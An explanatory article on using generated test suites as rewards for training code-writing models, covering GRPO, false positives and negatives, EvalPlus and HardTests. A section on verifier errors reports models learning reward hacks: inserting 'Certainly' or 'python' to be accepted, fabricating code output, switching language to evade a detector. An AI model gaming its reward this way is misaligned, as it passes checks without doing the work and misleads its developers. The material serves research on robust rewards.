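# Extra tests as a stricter reward for code-writing models: what training gains and which errors remain

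## How tests become a reward, and the two ways they can be wrong

Developers train language models to write code partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and each attempt receives a numerical reward that is used to update the model. For code, the reward usually comes from tests. A test runs a program on one input and compares the output with an expected output, so a computer can score thousands of attempts without a person reading them. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

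Many public collections of programming exercises have only a handful of tests per task, and a wrong program can pass them all. The common remedy is to generate many more tests, sometimes hundreds per task. These catch wrong programs, but some of them also reject correct ones, and a model in training then loses reward for writing a correct program.

### From a task to an update

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) divide one round of training into sampling, scoring, normalization and an update in *Rate or Fate?*. The model receives a task, such as the description of a function, and writes several programs for it, called rollouts. The training system runs every rollout against the reward suite, which is the set of tests that determines the reward. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 to a program that passes every test and 0 to any other. Some pipelines instead use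 the fraction of tests passed, as Zhang (2026) notes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The system then compares the rewards within the group of rollouts and adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring programs more probable and the others less probable.

A widely used method for the comparison and the update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the mathematical reasoning paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward, and scores each rollout by the difference between its actual and predicted reward. GRPO drops the second network and uses the average reward of the rollouts for the same task in place of the prediction. Because each rollout's score then depends on the others for that task, GRPO runs often draw far more samples per task than other methods do, according to the textbook *Reinforcement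 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question, while Zhang's experiments use 8.

For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every token of the rollout receives the same advantage. A positive value makes the rollout more probable and a negative value makes it less probable. The full method also limits the size of a single update and, in the original version, penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model.

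For example, if four of eight rollouts pass, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If only one of the eight passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the pass gets about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to that update. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in such rewards, describes two later variants. DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are equal, and Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation.

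The formula doesn't include correctness, so a wrong program that passes the tests gets the same advantage as a correct program that passes. If the wrong program is the only one in its group to pass, that advantage is large. Gupta and Joshi also conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

### One small function, both errors

In this example, the task is to return whether a given year, 1583 or later, is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar. Program A below is correct. Program B omits the rule for century years. The third function is the reference solution, which the developers trust and run to produce the expected outputs. Its author added a check for years before 1583, which the task does not require.

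```python
def program_a(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

def program_b(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

def reference(year):
    if year < 1583:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The task comes with three tests, and a generator has added two more.

| Test | Input | Expected output | Program A (correct) | Program B (wrong) |
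|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2023 | False | passes | passes |
| Original | 2024 | True | passes | passes |
| Original | 2000 | True | passes | passes |
| Extra, valid input | 1900 | False | passes | fails |
| Extra, invalid input | 1200 | False | fails | fails |

When the original three tests are the reward suite, program B gets a reward of 1. It is a false positive, which is a wrong program that the suite accepts. Adding a test for the year 1900 makes program B fail. The suite is now a hardened suite, meaning a reward suite made stricter with extra tests, and it makes no mistake on these two programs. Adding a test for the year 1200 introduces a new error. That year is outside the range the task allows, so the task doesn't define a right answer, but the test accepts only what the reference solution returns. Program A returns True and loses its reward. It is a false negative, which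 is a correct program that the suite rejects.

The two errors affect training differently. If the tests accept program B, the update reinforces it. The bad test on 1200 may reject all eight rollouts in a group, in which case the task drops out of the update. But if one rollout happens to include an unnecessary guard for early years, only that rollout passes. It receives +2.65, and the update makes the other seven programs less probable, even though some of them are correct.

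(Software testers often use the words the other way round. For them a false positive is a false alarm, a test that fails on good code, and some of the literature on generated tests follows that usage.)

Both errors are also persistent. Program B passes the same three tests every time the model writes it, and program A fails on 1200 every time. Zhang contrasts this with random noise in the reward, which tends to average out because it is drawn anew on each attempt. Zhang describes a persistent false positive as a standing reward for a particular wrong program on a particular task.

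When a program must pass every test, adding tests can make a suite reject more programs but never accept new ones. It can therefore remove false positives or add false negatives, but not the reverse. Replacing tests, however, can add false positives. For example, if a leap-year suite tested 1900 instead of 2000, it would accept a program that treats no century year as a leap year, which the original suite rejected.

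Larger test suites are also more likely to reject correct programs, because a single invalid test can be enough to fail one. Suppose that one generated test in a thousand is invalid, independently of the rest. A suite of 100 tests then contains at least one invalid test on about 10% of tasks, and a suite of 750 tests does on more than half. These figures overstate how often correct programs are rejected, since not every invalid test fails every correct program, but a generator that is right 99.9% of the time can still produce unreliable suites.

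### Error rates, and why precision depends on the model

He and colleagues treat a test suite as a classifier that sorts programs into accepted and rejected. Anyone with a trustworthy verdict on each program can then count true positives (TP, correct and accepted), false negatives (FN, correct and rejected), true negatives (TN, wrong and rejected) and false positives (FP, wrong and accepted). From these counts come three measures:

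- true positive rate, or recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of correct programs that the suite accepts
- true negative rate = TN / (TN + FP), the share of wrong programs that the suite rejects
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of accepted programs that are correct

For training, precision looks like the number to watch, since it is the fraction of paid rewards that went to correct code. It is also the easiest of the three to misread. The true positive rate concerns only correct programs and the true negative rate only wrong ones. Precision mixes both groups, and the proportions of the mixture depend on the model that wrote the programs. If c is the share of rollouts that are correct, TPR the true positive rate and TNR the true negative rate, then

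$$\text{precision} = \frac{c \cdot \text{TPR}}{c \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-c)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

Suppose a test suite has a true positive rate of 0.95 and a true negative rate of 0.90, and it grades 1,000 rollouts from models of different strength.

| Share of rollouts correct | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 99 | 9% |
| 10% | 95 | 90 | 51% |
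| 30% | 285 | 70 | 80% |
| 60% | 570 | 40 | 93% |
| 90% | 855 | 10 | 99% |

The tests are the same in every row, but almost half of the rewards go to wrong programs when the model gets one rollout in ten right, compared with about one in fifteen when it gets six in ten right. A precision figure measured on a strong model therefore doesn't apply to a weak one, and precision will drift upwards during training as the model improves, even if the tests don't change. Precision stays lowest on the hardest tasks, where passes are rare and GRPO gives a single pass the largest advantage.

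He et al. generated a test suite for programming-contest problems and compared its results with official verdicts. Among the programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small model, that passed the suite, 95% were correct on the easiest problems, but 56% were correct on problems at or above the fourth of seven difficulty levels. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, the figure on those harder problems was 82%.

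The share of correct rollouts probably does not explain all of that gap, because a suite's true negative rate also varies, depending on which mistakes the programs contain. In the study, 30% of the wrong programs written by the three language models failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of those written by human contestants. A suite without large inputs misses slow programs, so its true negative rate will be lower on code from language models than on code from people. The rate may also fall as models get better and their errors become subtler. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model that wrote the answers grew stronger. That verifier worked without a reference answer and outside training, and they treat the same effect in test suites as a hypothesis.

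### EvalPlus

Large sets of generated tests for short Python exercises go back to EvalPlus, a framework that Liu, Xia and colleagues introduced in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). They built it to correct benchmark scores, not to train models. They started with the HumanEval benchmark, which has 164 handwritten tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. For each task, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some sample inputs and asked for about 30 difficult new inputs. A program then altered these inputs according to their type, for instance by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it had about 1,000 more. They ran the reference solution on the inputs to get the expected outputs. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per task.

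On the extended tests, the share of tasks GPT-4 solved fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it on the extended ones. One of the newly caught errors was in a ChatGPT program that was supposed to return the sorted common elements of two lists. The program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which loses the order, but none of the original inputs exposed the mistake.

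Liu and colleagues also ran into both sources of false negatives, invalid inputs and wrong reference solutions. To exclude invalid inputs, they wrote contracts for 83 of the 164 tasks. A contract is a condition that an input must meet before it can become a test. In the leap-year example, the contract "year is at least 1583" would have discarded 1200. They also found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions. One was in a date checker that rejects 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. Tests generated from that function would have failed correct programs. They rewrote and tested all the reference solutions.

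Most of the added tests were redundant. About 16 tests per task, chosen partly by which wrong programs from other models they caught, lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, close to its 76.2% on the full set. The smaller set matters more for training than for a one-off evaluation, because training runs the tests on every rollout.

EvalPlus later extended a second benchmark, MBPP, which Liu and colleagues had named as future work. MBPP is a larger collection of crowd-sourced exercises with three tests each. According to EvalPlus' *Benchmarks*, the team's overview page, the extended HumanEval has 80 times as many tests as the original, and the extended MBPP, called MBPP+, has 35 times as many. EvalPlus then cut MBPP+ from 399 tasks to 378 because some of MBPP's original tests were wrong. It also improved the expected outputs and told users to expect scores about 4 percentage points higher on both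 the original and the extra tests.

### Paying the reward, or checking it from outside

EvalPlus began as a way to score finished models. In a training run, developers can add extra tests to the reward suite, where they determine which code is rewarded, or keep them out and use them to check a reward based on other tests.

A test used as a reward cannot also measure the errors that remain after training, as the leap-year function shows. Suppose that training on the three original tests leads a model to write program B every time. Its pass rate on the reward suite is 100%, but a held-out test on the year 1900 reveals the error. If that test is added to the reward suite and the model is trained again, program B no longer earns a reward. However, a program that counts every second century year as a leap year, instead of every fourth, still passes all four tests. If the model learns to write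 that program, the pass rate on the reward suite is again 100%, and only a test from outside the suite, such as one on the year 1800, would expose the error. The added test has ruled out one wrong program, but the suite's pass rate is no longer evidence about the wrong programs that remain, because training can raise it through false positives as well as correct programs.

Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that researchers report a trusted reward, one that plays no part in training, alongside the training reward. Zhang's experiments separate training from scoring in this way. One model trains on MBPP's original tests and another on the MBPP+ extra tests, and both are scored with the extra tests on tasks that neither saw in training. The separation is incomplete for the second model. The individual tests are new to it, but patterns from the test generator, such as a particular treatment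 of odd inputs, may recur across tasks, and the model could learn them.

Contest problems allow a better outside check because the websites that host them give official verdicts on submitted programs. He et al. submitted programs to these sites and could use the verdicts to check their generated tests, but the process was far too slow to provide rewards during training.

When the outside check is itself a set of generated tests, it has its own false negatives. A program that passes the reward suite but fails the extra tests may be wrong, like program B, which fails on 1900, or correct, like program A, which fails on 1200. The pass and fail results alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Zhang calls the missing information "a label that no test suite provides", and obtained it by auditing the disputed programs under written rules that a human adjudicator signed.

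## What random errors in the reward do to training

The simplest way to study a faulty reward suite is to treat its errors as random. Suppose the suite accepts each wrong program with probability FPR (the false positive rate) and rejects each correct program with probability FNR (the false negative rate), regardless of what the program looks like. Then FPR is 1 − TNR, and FNR is 1 − TPR. Real suites make persistent errors, not random ones. The random case is still useful because it shows how much of the reward's information survives the errors, and most experiments on faulty rewards have used it.

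### The expected reward

Let r* be the true reward, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the reward that the suite pays. A correct program gets 1 unless the suite wrongly rejects it, so its expected reward is 1 − FNR. A wrong program gets 1 only if the suite wrongly accepts it, so its expected reward is FPR. One equation covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + (1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR})\, r^*$$

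The first term is the same for every rollout, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean. This leaves the true reward multiplied by the factor in brackets. This factor is Youden's index, or J, which also equals TPR − FPR. It is 1 for a perfect suite, 0 for a suite that accepts correct and wrong programs equally often, and negative for a suite that accepts wrong programs more often than correct ones. A suite with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a true negative rate of 0.90 has a J of 0.85. Unlike precision, J doesn't depend on how many of the rollouts are correct.

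The size of the update does depend on that, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Rad and colleagues show that the expected advantage of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. Random false positives reduce this gap most on hard tasks, where false positives among the many wrong programs increase σ. With the suite just described, errors reduce the gap by 15%, from 2.00 to 1.70, if half of the rollouts are correct, and by 34%, from 3.33 to 2.19, if only a tenth are.

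### One group of eight rollouts

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The table shows the advantages when the test suite makes no errors, one false positive, one false negative, or one of each.

| Errors | Programs that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Total for the two correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 correct | +1.73 | −0.58 | +3.46 |
| One false positive | 2 correct, 1 wrong | +1.29 | −0.77 | +2.58 |
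| One false negative | 1 correct | +2.65 | −0.38 | +2.27 |
| One of each | 1 correct, 1 wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.15 |

After a false positive, the update still favours both correct programs, but less strongly, and it favours one wrong program just as much. After a false negative, it makes one correct program less probable and raises the probability of the other more than it would have without the error. The single false negative does more damage here because it affects one of only two correct programs, but it is also less likely. If both error rates are 10%, the chance of at least one false positive among the six wrong programs is 47%, and the chance of at least one false negative among the two correct programs is 19%.

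A task drops out of the update when its test suite accepts or rejects all eight programs, and some suites do this every time. A suite that always rejects, perhaps because one expected output is wrong, has a TPR and an FPR of 0 on that task, while both rates are 1 for a suite that always accepts. J is 0 in both cases. Gupta and Joshi point out that groups with equal rewards are common even when the verifier is correct.

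An average error rate can hide tasks whose test suites reject every program. A false negative rate of 10% might mean that the suites reject one correct program in ten on every task, or that a tenth of the suites reject everything. In the second case, the model loses a tenth of its training tasks and trains on the rest without false negatives.

Random errors can also produce an update where there should be none. If all eight programs in a group are wrong, a perfect test suite leaves the model unchanged. With a false positive rate of 10%, at least one program passes in 57% of these groups, and a program that passes alone gets an advantage of +2.65. Different programs wrongly pass in different groups, so over many groups these updates mostly cancel out.

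### The sign of Youden's index

To find out where such updates lead, Rad and colleagues sort the programs that a model might write for a task into a few recurring types of solution, some correct and some wrong. They then follow the total probability p of the wrong types. With one correct and one wrong type, many rollouts and small steps, p changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

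where η is the learning rate. Apart from J, every factor after the minus sign is positive as long as p lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong programs die out. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, wrong programs take over. Random errors then affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues summarize as "rate, not fate". The result has a precondition: a model that never writes a correct program can't learn from the reward, however good the tests are.

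J can be negative on a single task, though this seems unlikely for a whole collection of tests. For example, HumanEval's faulty date checker rejected 31 December 1999. If the generated inputs include that date, the resulting test suite rejects every correct program and accepts programs that repeat the checker's mistake.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python tasks with groups of eight rollouts. They treated the results of an existing test suite as correct, flipped them at chosen rates, and did five runs at each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

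| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear, but the claim about the end point is less secure because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind. Rad and colleagues say they can't tell from these runs where the curves would level off. The experiments also switched off the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With the penalty on, their theory predicts that training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that a smaller J moves this point closer to the reference model. Noise would then lower the final accuracy as well as slow training.

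The two runs at J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The formula for the gap, J/σ, offers an explanation. When the model solves 12.8% of its tasks, the gap is about 1.6 with false negatives only and about 0.7 with false positives only, because a suite that accepts 70% of wrong programs produces rewards that vary much more. In groups of eight the difference is smaller but in the same direction. Rad and colleagues' formulas predict the opposite for the last stage of training, when the share of wrong programs falls as 1/t² without false negatives and only as 1/t with them, but these runs ended long before that stage. False positives may therefore do more harm than false negatives when a model is usually wrong, but not when it is usually right.

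### Noise in single results and in whole groups

J doesn't measure how errors are distributed within a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) varied that distribution in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on the 374 training tasks of MBPP, with 16 rollouts per task and the fraction of the three tests passed as the reward. They added noise to the test results in four ways, each flipping passes to failures and failures to passes with the same probability p. They then evaluated the model on 90 validation problems with unaltered test results. The table gives the scores at p = 10%, where 100 means that every test passes.

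| What one random flip reverses | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| One test result of one rollout | 85.4 | 85.2 |
| All test results of one rollout | 86.4 | 86.3 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 89.3 | 88.1 |
| All test results for the whole group | 89.1 | 88.3 |

All four kinds of noise have the same expected reward, with a J of 0.8, but the first two harm training more. A second model, GLM4 9B, also did better with group-level noise. Most of these settings were run only once or twice, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

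There is a short derivation behind the last row. If every result in a group flips, each reward r becomes 1 − r. The mean becomes 1 minus the old mean and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage changes sign and keeps its size. In the group of eight above, the two correct programs would get −1.73 and the six wrong ones +0.58. This happens with probability p, and otherwise the advantages are unchanged. The expected advantages are therefore

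$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

where A stands for the clean advantages. At 20% noise the expected advantages keep 60% of their size, and at 50% they vanish. Flips of single rollouts are less orderly. They change which programs rank above which, and they change the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. The (1 − 2p) result also has limits: it concerns the raw gradient, before the limit on update size and the optimizer's own rescaling.

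Plesner and colleagues tested whole-group noise at more rates, with three to six runs per rate. They averaged two fixed evaluations late in each run to avoid picking its best result. Clean training scored 89.0 on this measure.

| Noise rate | Change in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
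| 25% | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The average loss stays within 1 point up to 20% noise and is about 2 points at 30%. But the intervals include losses of almost 3 points at 20% and more than 4 at 30%, and they reflect only the variation between training runs, not the choice of the 90 problems. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper by Plesner and colleagues as evidence that training tolerates up to 15% group-level noise. In the current version, Plesner and colleagues write that their estimates don't establish a general threshold.

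The noise didn't change the −0.25 penalty for responses without a properly marked code block. Before training, the model scored only 48.7, and its early responses often ran out of space before they finished. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to deliver a complete answer, which the noise didn't obscure. Plesner and colleagues can't separate that part from the rest of the improvement using their records.

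They also varied the two error rates separately, but this part of the study can't say which error is worse. For each group, one random draw decided whether all passes became failures, with probability a, and another decided whether all failures became passes, with probability b. If only one of these happens, every program in the group ends up with the same reward and the advantages are zero. If both happen, the advantages change sign, and if neither does, they stay as they were. The three outcomes have these probabilities:

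- unchanged: (1 − a)(1 − b)
- reversed: ab
- zero: a + b − 2ab

Swapping the false negative and false positive rates leaves the mix of updates practically unchanged. One run with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives reached a best score of 89.6, and one run with the rates swapped reached 87.8, so the difference has to come from chance.

### Errors that recur

In all of these experiments the noise is new at each attempt, whereas a test suite's errors persist across attempts. Plesner and colleagues draw new flips when a task comes up again, and they state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

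The leap-year task shows why it matters whether false positives are random. Suppose the reward suite is the original three tests. A model writes the correct program A in 20% of its rollouts, program B, which ignores the century rule, in 8%, and other wrong programs, which all fail, in 72%. The false positive rate is 8/80, or 10%, and J is 0.9. If those false positives were random, program B would earn a reward on one attempt in ten and program A on every attempt, so training would favor program A. With the real suite, program B also earns a reward on every attempt. Training makes both programs more common until every rollout passes and the advantages are all zero. If the two grow in proportion, two rollouts in seven are still wrong at that point. The tests are the same, but every wrong program the model now writes passes them, so the false positive rate is 100% and J is 0.

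In Rad and colleagues' model, GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever correct solution was most common at the start. A wrong program that consistently passes the tests gets the same reward as a correct one, so by the same logic it could displace the correct solution if it starts out more common.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors by training two models on sums of decimal numbers, with four rollouts per question. They call an error systematic if it depends on the question and the output. They started with an exact verifier and added one faulty rule at a time. The figures are the percentage of new sums that each model solved on the first attempt.

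| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output with the word "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
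| Accepts any output with the word "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The systematic false negative did little harm, because the models learned to avoid the marker. Even a rule that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by repeating words. The false positives were far more damaging. Under the rule for near misses, almost every rollout earned a reward by about step 50, which left little to learn from.

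The two trigger words had such different effects because of the behavior that came with them. Models that learned to write "Certainly" still did most of the arithmetic correctly, while those that learned to write "python" produced imitation code and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this by averaging the true advantage of all outputs that contain a trigger. When a trigger was common at the start, training usually plateaued if this average was positive and collapsed if it was negative. The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. When they halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing only errors on one side of the true value, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse.

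They also made the false positives less reliable. When the "python" rule fired only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting it. A correct answer always earns the reward, so training favors it over a trick that works only some of the time. With ordinary tests, however, a wrong program that passes is rewarded every time.

Test suites are less dangerous than these rules because their errors are harder to exploit across tasks. The word "python" earned a reward on every question, so a model could learn it once and use it everywhere. Program B earns a reward only on the leap-year task. Its mistake can carry over to other tasks only as a general habit, such as neglecting rare cases, and that habit is rewarded only where the tests omit those cases too. Measuring how much harm a real suite's false positives do therefore requires experiments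 like Zhang's, which used the errors already in MBPP's own tests.

### Correcting the reward

If the error rates are known, it is possible to undo random errors on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do it. The backward correction solves the equation for the expected reward:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

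With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a failure. Up to rounding, a correct program then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. When J (1 − FPR − FNR) is small, dividing by it magnifies the random variation along with the signal.

GRPO computes advantages by subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. This normalization cancels the correction completely, because the correction only replaces two reward values with two others in the same order. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalization and use the corrected values directly as advantages.

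Their forward correction needs only the false negative rate (FNR). It weights each pass by FNR and each failure by FNR − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in this example. A correct program then gets 0 on average and a wrong one gets −0.7, which is −J. Penalizing wrong programs is enough, because making them less probable makes correct ones more probable.

They tested this mainly on mathematics. A rule-based checker graded the answers, and a small language model rechecked a sample of the rejected ones to estimate the false negative rate. For four models, the forward correction raised the average score over six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with the rule-based checker alone. In a separate experiment, they made the false negative rate depend on the format of the answer, contrary to their assumption. Training without the correction lowered the score from 20.3 to 17.6, while training with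 it reached 31.9. The verdicts in that experiment were repeatable only for identical responses, so a small rewording could change them, whereas a test suite accepts program B however it is worded.

*Where the Verifier Fails*, a 2026 audit of verifiers, distinguishes correcting the reward, which requires the error rates, from analysing systematic errors, which requires the pattern of those errors. The corrections fail for program B because they assign one value to every pass and another to every failure. Programs A and B both pass, so they receive the same reward whatever the two values are. Adding a test on the year 1900 would favour program A.

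## HardTests: generated contest tests compared with official verdicts

Contest websites rarely publish the tests behind their official verdicts, so developers who train models on contest problems need substitutes. HardTests (He et al.) introduces a collection of generated test suites for such problems and compares it with two older collections, TACO and CodeContests. TACO includes additional test inputs written directly by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. CodeContests makes new inputs by randomly altering existing ones, which can produce invalid inputs.

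### How the pipeline builds a test suite

GPT-4o also generates the tests in HardTests, but mostly by writing programs that produce the inputs. In one problem from the contest site AtCoder, for example, the input lists the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row, and the task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes uphill. A language model can't reliably write out that many valid numbers, but it can write a short program that generates them.

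The pipeline starts with an input validator, a function that checks an input against the rules of the problem. It does the same job as the contracts in EvalPlus. GPT-4o writes the validator from the problem statement and a reference solution. It is instructed to check everything the statement guarantees, but it is allowed to skip a rule that would take too long to verify, so some invalid inputs may get through.

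GPT-4o then produces three kinds of input:

- **Direct inputs.** The model writes up to ten short inputs itself, similar to the samples in the problem statement.
- **Random inputs.** It writes a generator that returns a new random input on each call, and the pipeline calls it 20 times. If the answer to a problem is "Yes" or "No", random inputs may nearly always give the same answer. The model then writes a separate generator for each answer, and the pipeline calls each one ten times.
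- **Hacking inputs.** The model lists wrong or slow programs that someone might plausibly submit, and writes generators meant to make them fail. The pipeline calls each of these ten times.

In the walking problem, a slow program starts a new walk from every square. Random heights don't expose it, because most walks end after a step or two and the program finishes in time even with 100,000 squares. One of the hacking generators produces heights that fall steadily. Every walk then continues to the last square, so the program needs about 5 billion steps and exceeds the time limit.

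Language models seem to have particular trouble writing tests that expose slow programs. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) introduces a benchmark for models that write contest tests. GPT-4.1 scored 42.0 on programs with wrong answers but 20.9 on programs that exceed the time limit, and all the models scored well below human experts.

To get the expected outputs, the pipeline runs up to eight reference solutions on every input that passes the validator. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, it keeps the inputs on which they agree, with the shared outputs, and discards the rest. In the leap-year task, a second reference solution without the unnecessary guard would give a different output for the year 1200, so the pipeline would discard that test. Two reference solutions with the same mistake would still produce a bad test. Some of the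 reference solutions come from TACO and have only passed TACO's own tests. He and colleagues rate the reliability of these solutions as medium because those tests accept some wrong programs.

For 25.4% of the problems, comparing outputs as text isn't enough, so GPT-4o also writes a checker, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. One AtCoder problem requires the quotient of two numbers with an error of at most 0.001. A correct program that printed ten decimal places failed TACO's tests because its output didn't match the expected text, but it passed with the HardTests checker.

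The pipeline produced a test suite for 81.9% of the 32,500 problems that had a reference solution and used plain text input and output. The most common reasons for failure were that no reference solution ran without errors (6.6%) and that the outputs couldn't be confirmed (5.9%). He and colleagues therefore report 26,600 problems in the published version of their paper. These have an average of 39 tests each, compared with 764 per task in HumanEval+.

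HardTests also evaluates a variant for problems without a reference solution. A model writes a simple but slow solution, which supplies the expected outputs for ten small edge cases. An eleventh test uses the largest allowed input and checks only that the program finishes in time. On 165 AtCoder problems with 50 programs each, this variant wrongly accepted 17.7% of the wrong programs and wrongly rejected 2.2% of the correct ones. For AceCoder, an earlier method in which a model writes inputs and outputs together, the rates were 32.5% and 2.6%.

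### Precision and recall against the official verdicts

HardTests graded ten programs per problem from each of three language models: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, its 14B version and GPT-4o. For 653 AtCoder problems, the researchers ran the programs on an archived copy of the official tests, which AtCoder used to publish. For 600 problems from Codeforces, another contest site, they submitted programs to the site. They also took ten human submissions per Codeforces problem from a public dataset that includes the official verdicts.

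The table shows precision and recall in percent, averaged over four difficulty levels. CodeContests has no tests for AtCoder, so He and colleagues applied its method themselves.

| Programs | TACO: precision / recall | CodeContests: precision / recall | HardTests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder, Qwen 7B | 71.1 / 77.1 | 56.4 / 84.6 | 85.2 / 94.4 |
| AtCoder, Qwen 14B | 79.4 / 74.1 | 65.7 / 85.6 | 89.5 / 96.8 |
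| AtCoder, GPT-4o | 89.1 / 71.6 | 84.3 / 85.4 | 95.0 / 98.3 |
| Codeforces, Qwen 7B | 50.4 / 79.6 | 45.0 / 83.6 | 69.8 / 87.5 |
| Codeforces, Qwen 14B | 61.1 / 85.6 | 56.0 / 93.4 | 71.4 / 92.5 |
| Codeforces, GPT-4o | 86.9 / 78.7 | 85.0 / 91.5 | 91.8 / 94.9 |
| Codeforces, people | 81.5 / 80.8 | 77.9 / 86.3 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

On code from language models, HardTests scores better than TACO on both measures in every row. TACO rejects about a quarter of the correct AtCoder programs. Switching to HardTests replaces TACO's tests with ones that wrongly accept fewer programs and wrongly reject fewer, so the change is more than an increase in strictness.

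The Codeforces figures for language models are less certain than the others. HardTests reports submitting only 5% of the programs on which all three suites agreed but 50% of those on which they conflicted, and it describes no weighting to correct for this. Without weighting, disputed programs count ten times as heavily as undisputed ones, which makes the suites look less accurate and widens the differences in their measured accuracy.

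HardTests also states that TACO's false positive rate exceeds 90% on difficult problems. This figure appears to come from TACO's precision of 9.8% for the 7B model on the hardest Codeforces problems, which means that about nine in ten of the programs TACO accepted were wrong. The false positive rate would be the share of wrong programs that TACO accepted.

### The hardest AtCoder problems

The hardest AtCoder group contains problems at the fourth of seven difficulty levels or above. For the 7B model, the first version of the paper (May 2025) reports precision of 60.00% with HardTests, compared with 21.67% with TACO, and recall of 94.74%, compared with 68.42%. The current version has revised figures. The percentages correspond to small numbers of programs, and this table shows the smallest counts that fit them.

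| Version and suite | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, TACO | 13 of 19 | 47 | 21.67% | 68.42% |
| First version, HardTests | 18 of 19 | 12 | 60.00% | 94.74% |
| Current version, TACO | 13 of 15 | 37 | 26.00% | 86.67% |
| Current version, HardTests | 14 of 15 | 10 | 58.33% | 93.33% |

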